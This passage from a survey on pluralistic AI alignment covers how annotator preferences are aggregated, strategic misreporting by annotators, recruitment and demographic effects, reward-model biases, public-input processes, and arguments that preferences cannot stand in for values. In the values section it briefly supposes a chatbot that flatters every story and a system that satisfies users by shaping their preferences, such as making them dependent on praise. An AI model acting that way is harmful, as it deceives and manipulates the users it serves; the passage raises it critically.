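GLHF reduced worst-group distortion by 0.20 compared with NLHF (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25). Serving the four coffees at random, which requires no training, achieved most of that reduction, and GLHF improved on it by only 0.04. Training a single policy for everyone raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

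The last column comes from a second test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Two of the explanations were factually wrong, so choosing at random did badly. In both tests the simulated users always chose the option they had rated higher. The distortion bound is infinite in that case, so these results are evidence of how the method behaves but don't test the theorem. When the researchers added Bradley-Terry noise with $b = 4$, GLHF still did better than NLHF on coffee, by 1.09 to 1.27.

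The researchers describe both studies as exploratory. They picked the coffee groups by judgment, after looking at part of the data. The method also learns a separate policy for each prompt over a fixed list of answers, unlike a language model, which has to generalize to new prompts. It protects only groups that someone has named in advance.

### When annotators misreport

The examples so far assume that annotators report honestly. Suppose five annotators report utilities for P, Q and R, and the developer picks the option with the highest average. Four annotators have the majority's values and the fifth has the minority's. If all five report honestly, the developer picks P, which is worth nothing to the fifth annotator. If the fifth annotator reports 50 for R instead of the true 9, the developer picks R. The fifth annotator's true utility then rises from 0 to 9, the others' utilities each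 drop from 10 to 2, and the true average falls from 8 to 3.4. The developer would receive the same reports if R really were worth 50 to the fifth annotator, so a rule that responds to strong preferences also responds to exaggerated ones.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the worst-off rule. If the fifth annotator claims that Q is worth only 1, the lowest values become 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. The rule then selects R, which is worth 9 to that annotator, instead of Q, which is worth 6.

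Ordinal labels prevent annotators from exaggerating the strength of their preferences, but not from misreporting their rankings. In the example with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% ranking B, C, A, the Borda count picks B. If the 60% falsely rank B last, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Population-proportional alignment can be manipulated the same way. If the majority falsely ranks Q below R, Q's limit drops to zero and P's probability rises from 67% to 80%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share $w$ of the population can never raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$. In their film test, misreporting by one group raised its favorite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF. Under one version of their method, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

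In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether any training method can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average utility is strategyproof. For the second method, they construct a case where one annotator exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. This brings average utility close to zero, even though a value near the maximum was available.

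They then prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method for $k$ annotators will in some cases deliver at most $1/k$ of the best average utility. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter fails when the other annotators disagree with that voter, and choosing between two fixed options fails when both are nearly worthless.

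The exact proportional rule draws the voter at random, which is fairer, and nobody gains by lying about their favorite. In the P, Q, R example, it gives an average of 7.08 out of a possible 8. But suppose each of five annotators has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value a sixth answer at 0.99. A random draw then gives each annotator an average of 0.2, instead of the 0.99 they would get from the sixth answer.

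Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the impossibility by accepting a small incentive to misreport and adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. It estimates each annotator's weights from that person's own labels, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five annotators give a feature the weights −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the last annotator exaggerates and reports 300, the mean jumps to 60.4 but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates are uncertain, the algorithm scores each policy using the least favorable medians consistent with the labels, then picks the policy with the highest score.

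The most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels from each annotator, provided those labels cover the relevant features well. With $k$ annotators, the shortfall in average utility is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the labels cover the best policy. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second, so each annotator must also provide many more labels. Policies must also be able to adjust every feature independently, which is hard with text because adding a warning, for example, also makes the answer longer.

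For average utility to be close to the best possible, the median of the annotators' weights must also approach their mean. It does not when a minority has much more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the median effect of mentioning the grant is −1 no matter how many students take part, so the algorithm leaves the grant out even though the mean effect is positive.

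## Whose judgments enter the data

The rules for combining preferences take the set of annotators as given. The 80% and 20% in the earlier examples are shares of recruited and instructed annotators, and the shares among users or the wider public may differ. The people who wrote the pretraining text also have an influence, because a reward model starts as a pretrained language model that already has biases.

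### Instructions and recruitment

Developers shape the labels by telling annotators what to look for. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by level of violence. The researchers focused so much on high agreement that their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that classification, even though the people applying the scheme agreed on it.

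Kraus and Kroll conclude that annotation instructions should depend on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement comes from mistakes and should be removed. Judging whether a sentence is sexist draws on a person's own experience and beliefs. For such tasks, they advise against exhaustive definitions and recommend annotators who represent the relevant population. This advice partly conflicts with the proposal, described earlier, to replace "helpful" with separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Narrow questions make annotators' answers easier to compare, but they also let the person writing them decide which qualities count.

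Screening annotators can have a similar effect. Suppose a fifth of candidates consistently prefer short answers, the developer's staff prefer long ones, and candidates must match the staff's choices on a test to be hired. The test removes that fifth, and the labels then look unanimous.

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published some details about their annotators. After that year, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training, according to a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis cited by Xu and colleagues. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a 70/30 split in the labels reflects the preferences of the model's users or only those of one recruiting firm's workforce.

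### What PRISM shows about group differences

Research datasets fill part of this gap. For PRISM, the dataset in which some people gave identical replies different scores, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Two samples of 300, one in the UK and one in the US, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also ran 33 national studies in other countries, using quotas to recruit similar numbers of participants from each world region because Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. The participants were born in 75 countries, but they all spoke English, and the sample still leaned White, Western and educated.

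Each participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something related to their values and two on something controversial where they lived. They rated replies from 21 models without guidelines on what makes a reply good. In the survey, they gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Alignment with values averaged 54, and the scores varied widely, so people disagreed even about whether a model should reflect values at all.

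Demographic groups differed in the topics they discussed. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Black participants discussed climate change less than White ones. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. When annotators choose their own topics, a disproportionate share of the labels on abortion can therefore come from Americans, even if they are a minority of the annotators.

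Participants from different places also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different orders among the top ten models. But differences remained when people asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, and the two groups differed in which replies they liked.

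Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to votes from the public comparison site Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena, and some open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did significantly better. The researchers suggest the difference may come from the people, their incentives or the topics, since Arena attracts more coding and other practical tasks. PRISM also limited replies to about 50 words, which may have hidden some models' strengths. A developer who trains a model on Arena votes is fitting it to the preferences of self-selected visitors on questions of their own choosing.

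Data that link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters are still scarce. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies personalized training, uses PRISM because few other datasets have the necessary features.

### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether differences between groups carry over into trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see a wide range of problematic text.

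Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in every group. This fits the earlier finding that demographic traits explained only about 2% of the variation in people's harm ratings.

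The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers. The table shows how much the average score changed with each choice.

| Ratings used in training | Compared with | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity −0.035 |
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness +0.049 |
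| White participants' | Black participants' | Emotional awareness +0.046 |
| Five-point scale | Two-point scale | Toxicity −0.044 |
| Every rating | Average rating for each answer | Toxicity −0.013 |
| Every rating | Majority vote | Toxicity −0.084 |
| Every rating | Only unanimous ratings | Toxicity −0.203 |

Some differences between groups carried over into the trained models, but they were small. A group that rates every answer slightly higher still ranks the answers the same way, so the differences between the models must come from how the groups ranked the answers or from how the researchers turned ratings into pairs for DPO.

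Toxicity depended more on how the researchers processed the ratings than on whether women or men supplied them. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer. But the amount of data may explain part of the effect. The 1,761 answers received 5,475 toxicity ratings. A majority vote leaves at most one label per answer. Requiring unanimity discards about 85% of the answers, because raters who differed by even one point on the scale counted as disagreeing. The two-point scale also dropped all neutral ratings.

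Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and hides who disagreed, but it reduced toxicity about as much as keeping every rating. Picking one person's rating at random reduced toxicity much less. These results support using everyone's ratings and how high or low they are, but they are weak evidence for preserving minority views. GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by a single standard of toxicity. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they don't show whether women, conservatives or Black users would prefer the model trained on their own group's ratings.

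### Whose opinions reward models match

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared language models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of different groups of Americans to see whose opinions the models reflect. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied a similar test to seven open reward models, mostly using data from 2024. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the percentage of each of 60 groups that chose each answer.

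Agreement with people in general depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, the models' agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of groups by agreement was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

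This consistency doesn't prove that the reward models share the opinions of the groups they match best. If a model gives two answers nearly equal scores, Elle's method turns them into about 52% and 48%. That is closer to a group split 50–50 than to one split 90–10, whichever answer the second group favors. More divided groups could therefore rank higher with every model whose scores are fairly even.

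Elle also tried adding a description of the target group to the prompt. This rarely brought the reward models' scores closer to that group's opinions, and most models did better without it. Developers therefore can't rely on such a description to correct for a narrow set of annotators.

Newer reward models still have uneven social biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) evaluates 27 of them and examines five in detail. Leading models gave higher scores to text that contradicted stereotypes about race or religion, but also to text that expressed stereotypes about gender or professions. These tendencies can cancel out, so an overall bias score near zero doesn't mean that a model is neutral.

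### Leanings from pretraining

Two reward models trained on the same labels can still differ in what they reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that the same developer built from the same preference data. When scoring responses to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the model based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

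To test how general this was, the researchers had ten leading reward models score words as answers to 54 such prompts. They used an established list of words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 were about agency.

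The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To find out how much human labels change this difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

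These experiments used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and one-word answers, so they don't show how much the leanings affect a full reply to an ordinary question. They do show that a model already has leanings before it is trained on annotators' labels. In RLHF, the pretrained model can influence the result through both the reward model built on it and the reference policy. Annotators know that they are giving feedback, but Kirk and colleagues point out that people whose writing developers collect from the internet take part involuntarily.

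### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public for rules or priorities, as well as hiring annotators. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which organizes public consultations on AI, asked 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the country's demographics, what mattered most for making AI safe. Participants ranked statements and added their own. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results, but didn't promise to follow them.

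In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic trained a model on rules drawn from public input. They used Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements, to ask about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. The organizers turned the results into a constitution, a list of written principles, and trained the model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques and revises its own answers to follow those principles.

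*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a baseline model and did equally well on other tasks. This shows that public input can produce a usable model. However, the bias results don't measure how well the model follows the principles people chose. The public voted on those principles, but a model interpreted them to produce the training signal. The participants' decisions applied to one experimental model, and Anthropic kept control over the constitution for its products.

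OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A third lived in the US, and all could read English. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

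OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. The Spec can be interpreted in different ways, and OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec's text.

Researchers and reasoning models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Changes to the highest-level rules were also less likely to pass, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others. OpenAI had reasons to keep this control, since a person judging one answer about politics can't see what happens when a chatbot gives similar answers to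 millions of people, and its reviewers considered risks such as mass manipulation. But the same company wrote the Spec, chose the prompts, interpreted the responses and made the final decision.

The published account reports changes to the document but no measured change in a model's behavior. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

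### Would a representative sample be enough?

Better recruitment would remove some distortions. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from survey research: defining the target population, setting quotas for different groups, recruiting through several channels and weighting the results afterwards. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 15 of 300 annotators, or 5%. Weighting its members' labels at 4.75 and everyone else's at 1 restores the group's share. But the standard error of a percentage based on 15 people can be as high as 13 points, and those 15 may differ from the rest of their group if they all do paid studies online.

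Someone also has to choose which population the sample should represent and which traits it should match. PRISM's national samples match the census on ethnicity but not on income, while Collective Constitutional AI sought a sample balanced on income and geography. The US has about 4% of the world's people but supplied a third of the participants in OpenAI's survey. That share might suit a product with many American users, but it is too large for a model meant to represent humanity.

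To test what a better sample achieves, Kirk and colleagues drew random panels from PRISM, let each panel pick the language model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Larger representative panels made better choices than smaller ones, and panels of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. In the US data, panels of 100 white participants did better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who judged panels only by average satisfaction would therefore have a reason to exclude the minority.

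No panel could have found a model that suited everyone. When participants chose among four models, even the most popular one in the US sample was chosen only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Majority dominance remains a problem even when the sample is perfectly representative. If 80% of the population prefers one answer, about 80% of the annotators will too, and training with a small β will still enlarge that majority. A representative sample of students would still vote against mentioning the Pell Grant. Chua and colleagues chose their 20 participants to cover Malaysia's main ethnic groups, but keeping only the top answer still discarded other answers that most judges had accepted.

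In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported keeping privileges for the Bumiputera, an official category that includes Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% favored equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Opinion differed widely between groups: 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment. A reward model trained on a representative sample would score the two positions about equally, unless the prompt revealed who was asking.

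Some of the people a model affects will be missing from any practical sample. PRISM and OpenAI's survey both required English, and PRISM excluded anyone under 18. Others are absent because they aren't the user. A landlord who asks a chatbot for an eviction letter may give the most intimidating draft the highest rating, but the tenant who will receive the letter doesn't rate it. A representative sample would include tenants, but if they are told to pick the letter that is more helpful to the user, they will also be judging it on the landlord's behalf.

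## Whether preferences can stand in for values

A preference label records a choice made in answer to a particular question, whereas a value, such as honesty or kindness, is a standard that a person uses to judge many choices, including their own. A tenant asked which of two eviction letters better helps the landlord may pick the more threatening one without approving of threatening tenants.

### Choosing praise and valuing honesty

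Suppose a writer shows a chatbot a short story and gets two replies. One calls the story moving and ready to send to magazines. The other points out that the second page gives away the ending. The writer picks the first reply and enjoys it. Yet she would say she wants honesty from a reader, and she would be dismayed to learn that the chatbot praises every story.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. The writer prefers the praise in the first two senses but the criticism in the third. Her label isn't a mistake, and she might well choose the praise again next week, so asking her again wouldn't reveal the conflict.

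Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Honesty, humor and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Because the writer's label records only a preference, a reward model could learn from it that praise is good, that a confident tone is good, or that beginners deserve encouragement. These lessons lead to different replies in a new case, such as a question about a business plan, and only the writer's reasons would show which one she meant.

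Sometimes a person has no preference between two options but doesn't consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data can't reveal people's values in such cases. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

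### Three jobs an annotator can have

Whether the gap between preferences and values matters depends on what the developer wants from annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of their role. In the first, annotators extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. In the third, they have authority, so their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

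| Role of annotators | What disagreement means | Whom to recruit | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | Some annotators misjudged what the developer wants | People who tend to agree with the developer | One verdict per pair, which the developer may overrule |
| Give evidence about a fact | Someone is wrong | People with relevant knowledge | Usually one verdict, for example by majority |
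| Give evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | Members of the public want different things | A random, representative sample | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

This choice matters a lot for the question in *Diverging Preferences* about physically disciplining a pet. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the answer that rejects the idea and 40 choose the one that lists acceptable ways to do it.

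If annotators extend the developer's judgment, the developer's policy determines which labels are correct. If that policy is to answer all lawful questions, the 60 who rejected the answer misapplied it, and the developer can correct their labels or replace them. If annotators give evidence about whether physical punishment harms animals, the developer should ask vets and animal behaviorists, and can reasonably take a majority vote among them. If annotators give evidence about what the community thinks, the 60/40 split is the result to keep, and a majority vote would discard it. A model trained on the split might tell the user that many people object to hitting a pet. If annotators have authority, majority rule makes the rejection binding even on a developer who disagrees, provided the 100 are a representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept their decision.

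Developers often mix these accounts. Coyne places InstructGPT under the first because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also counted it against job candidates if they agreed with the developers' labels less than 75% of the time. But they told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standard to apply. Some annotators may have guessed at the company's view while others gave their own. Coyne suggests that such mixtures partly explain low agreement, but nobody seems to have tested this.

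A company can't consistently remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff and also claim that its annotators represent the public. Coyne warns that such a claim can make annotators seem responsible for behavior that the company still controls. Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne classifies under authority, comes close to this problem. The developer decides which groups' labels count and in what proportion, so the jury has a weak claim to independence.

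Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and using a suitable account for each. Experts would judge a drug dose. The developer could decide on the chatbot's tone, because it has a stake in how its product sounds. The public would decide whether the chatbot takes sides on a political controversy. The pet question also divides into what punishment does to animals, what the community finds offensive, and whether a chatbot should answer at all. The policy still has to produce one answer, so someone must weigh the parts against each other. Coyne accepts this and replies that the same three accounts apply to the weighing. This does not settle who decides when a company and the public disagree about which account applies.

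### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence about the right target for alignment, but not the target itself. They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving math homework, where people readily trade one quality against another. A general assistant that serves someone for years is a harder case, because the person's preferences change, partly in response to the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that satisfying people's expressed preferences does not prove that a system respects their agency, since it could also satisfy those preferences by shaping them, for example by making a user dependent on praise.

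They propose a standard for each role instead. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, puts the user's values before a passing request, and refuses to harm others. Specifying the role can settle some disputes that pooling labels can't. For example, a tool for assessing manuscripts should mention the weak ending, but a writing tutor for seven-year-olds might let it pass.

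Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that much of RLHF already works like this, whatever developers call it. An annotator who judges which answer follows the instructions better is applying a criterion, not reporting which answer they would enjoy. This description fits InstructGPT better than Arena and PRISM, whose participants rate answers to their own questions without guidelines.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people affected should negotiate the standards. They imagine a developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up these answers measures enjoyment but ignores the claims of copyright holders, who might reasonably have a veto. In the eviction case, a negotiated standard could allow a firm, accurate letter and rule out threats, even if every landlord preferred them. The difficulty is deciding who gets a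 veto, since almost any answer displeases someone.

### Fair principles among people who disagree

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six things that an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He objects to revealed preferences partly because people choose things that harm them and sometimes want to control or hurt others. People also adapt their wishes to their circumstances. A student from a poor family who has never thought of college as possible may prefer an answer about jobs to one about the Pell Grant. Better information might help that student, but it wouldn't remove a malicious person's wish to hurt others.

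Gabriel concludes that AI should be aligned with values, in the form of principles that combine a user's wishes with limits on what the system may do. Someone has to choose those principles. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it, because, as the philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people hold conflicting views about how to live. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore thinks alignment needs principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality.

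He considers several ways to find them. One is to look for principles that people already endorse for different reasons, and human rights are the leading candidate. Rights against violence have wide support but give no guidance on most requests to a chatbot. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position or beliefs. Someone who could be either the landlord or the tenant would probably accept a chatbot that drafts a clear eviction letter and reject one that invents legal threats. The veil helps less with the short story, because the person who enjoys the praise is also the one it later harms.

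A third way is to combine people's views by voting or discussion, which brings back the difficulties of social choice. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling apply the demand for fairness to the common formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They object that the formula gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that it has the wrong kind of justification.

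### The case for keeping preferences

Preferences have a practical advantage over values because anyone can record them. Gabriel grants that they rely on accessible data and can help a system respond to people in real time. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, preference-based methods will probably remain important because behavioral data are abundant. A stated value can also be a less reliable guide than a preference. The writer may say she wants honesty because it sounds admirable, while her choice of praise shows what she really wants from a chatbot late at night.

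Using people's choices also respects their judgment. A developer who overrides the writer's choice for her own good is claiming to know better than she does what is good for her. Gabriel concedes that aligning a model with informed preferences means applying a corrective filter to the preferences people show, and somebody has to design that filter.

The alternatives to preferences also depend on people's judgments. Gabriel notes that if a system learns morality from examples, someone has to decide whose conduct it should copy. The same is true of principles and roles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgments of ideal assistance, and the obvious way to collect those is to have annotators compare answers. The annotators would be answering a better question but still producing preference labels.

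These replies largely resolve the writer's case. A developer can ask her to choose between two assistants, one that praises everything and one that is honest, much as Whitfill and Slocum had annotators compare whole models. If she picks the honest one, her broader preference corrects her narrower one without an outsider overruling her. The replies work much less well for the tenant and the copyright holder, who aren't the users. The developer can survey them too, but then needs a rule for weighing the tenant's preferences against the landlord's. Preferences alone can't supply that rule, which is the critics' strongest point.

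### When both answers are acceptable

A preference label records one answer as better even when the annotator would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues let their Malaysian participants accept any number of the three answers to a prompt, and in 225 of 321 cases (70%) a participant accepted more than one. On a question about using the Malay language in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and office norms.

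The study's more striking figures need caution. If only the most accepted answer to each prompt counts, the first answer wins 57 times, the second 36 and the third 14. But the three answers had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, so the first answer's lead seems to come from the method of counting. Answers tied for most accepted on 44 of the 107 prompts, and if the researchers gave ties to the answer listed first, that alone could explain much of its lead. The study also reports that all three judges accepted at least two answers on 21.5% of prompts, but random acceptance at the same overall rate would produce about 18%.

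The basic finding doesn't depend on these figures. People who were allowed to accept several answers usually did, so a label that names one winner leaves out other answers they found acceptable. It is less clear what the label leaves out about their preferences, because the researchers collected no forced choices. For example, the three judges of the language question might all have preferred the practical answer.

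Acceptability ratings are useful because they distinguish disliking an answer from objecting to it. Among the 60 annotators who rejected the list of ways to discipline a pet, some may merely have liked the other answer better, while others may have found the list intolerable. Only the second group has grounds to complain if the chatbot gives it. Training on a preference between two acceptable answers makes the chatbot less likely to give the rejected one, even if nobody objects to it. A developer with acceptability ratings could avoid this by training only on pairs in which one answer is acceptable and the other isn't.

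Training a model on which answers people find acceptable would have drawbacks too. A dull answer and an excellent one can both be acceptable, so the model would not learn to favor the excellent one. Participants also differed in how many answers they accepted, with averages ranging from 1.33 to 2.69 out of three. As with numerical ratings, nobody can tell from the marks alone whether someone who accepts fewer answers has higher standards or just a stricter definition of "acceptable".

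### Principles in writing

Coyne points out that Constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles, still relies on human judgment even though it seems to need no comparisons by annotators. The principles reflect some of the views of the people who chose them, and the model learns what a word like "harmful" means from its training text.

People also agree on the words for principles more easily than on what the principles require. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what these principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. For example, two people can both endorse fairness when one means only that a system should be free of bias and the other also cares who gains and loses from it. The convergence was also partly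 due to who wrote the documents. Companies produced the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

The same thing happens with rules for a chatbot. Almost everyone could accept "be honest but kind" and still disagree about the short story. "Always mention the most serious weakness" would settle the case, but people who think a first story needs only encouragement wouldn't support it. "Don't encourage cruelty to animals" leaves open whether squirting a cat with water is cruel. A list of banned methods would answer that, but the 60 and the 40 would then disagree about the list.

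*Beyond Preferences* (2026), which is separate from Zhi-Xuan's similarly titled paper, learns principles from people's reasons and evaluates both the resulting constitution and the model trained on it. Its criteria include generality, clarity and coherence, drawn from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, and fairness and consensus, drawn from Rawls. The examples above suggest that clarity and consensus will often conflict, because precise wording lets more people see that they disagree with a rule.

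Even when people disagree about a published principle, it is an improvement on private labels, because they can read it, object to its wording and check an answer against it.

### Talking it through

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favors principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse, with some variation for local customs. Discussion settled most of the summarization researchers' disagreements, but they were colleagues with a shared task, so their success is weak evidence that discussion would settle disagreements between strangers over abortion or hitting a dog.

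Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI are all inadequate for moral disputes of that kind. They argue that none of these methods gives sufficient reason to think a controversial answer is right or makes that answer politically legitimate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that people won't agree. Each group can use its own standards when a system hardly affects outsiders, which would work for feedback on short stories. When outsiders are affected, the parties may at least agree on minimal safety standards. Developers could also follow norms that people *would* agree to, which saves negotiating every case. This last suggestion gives a lot of power to whoever predicts what people would agree to. In the pet case, the 60 and the 40 could each sincerely predict that the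 other side would eventually agree with them.

They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for everyone's preferences. The 84 ethics documents support this for the wording of norms, but applying the norms is harder. If deliberation ends with 60 people against the list and 40 for it, the chatbot still has to answer the user. The group will probably have to vote, which means choosing a voting rule and deciding whether the 40 should ever get their way.
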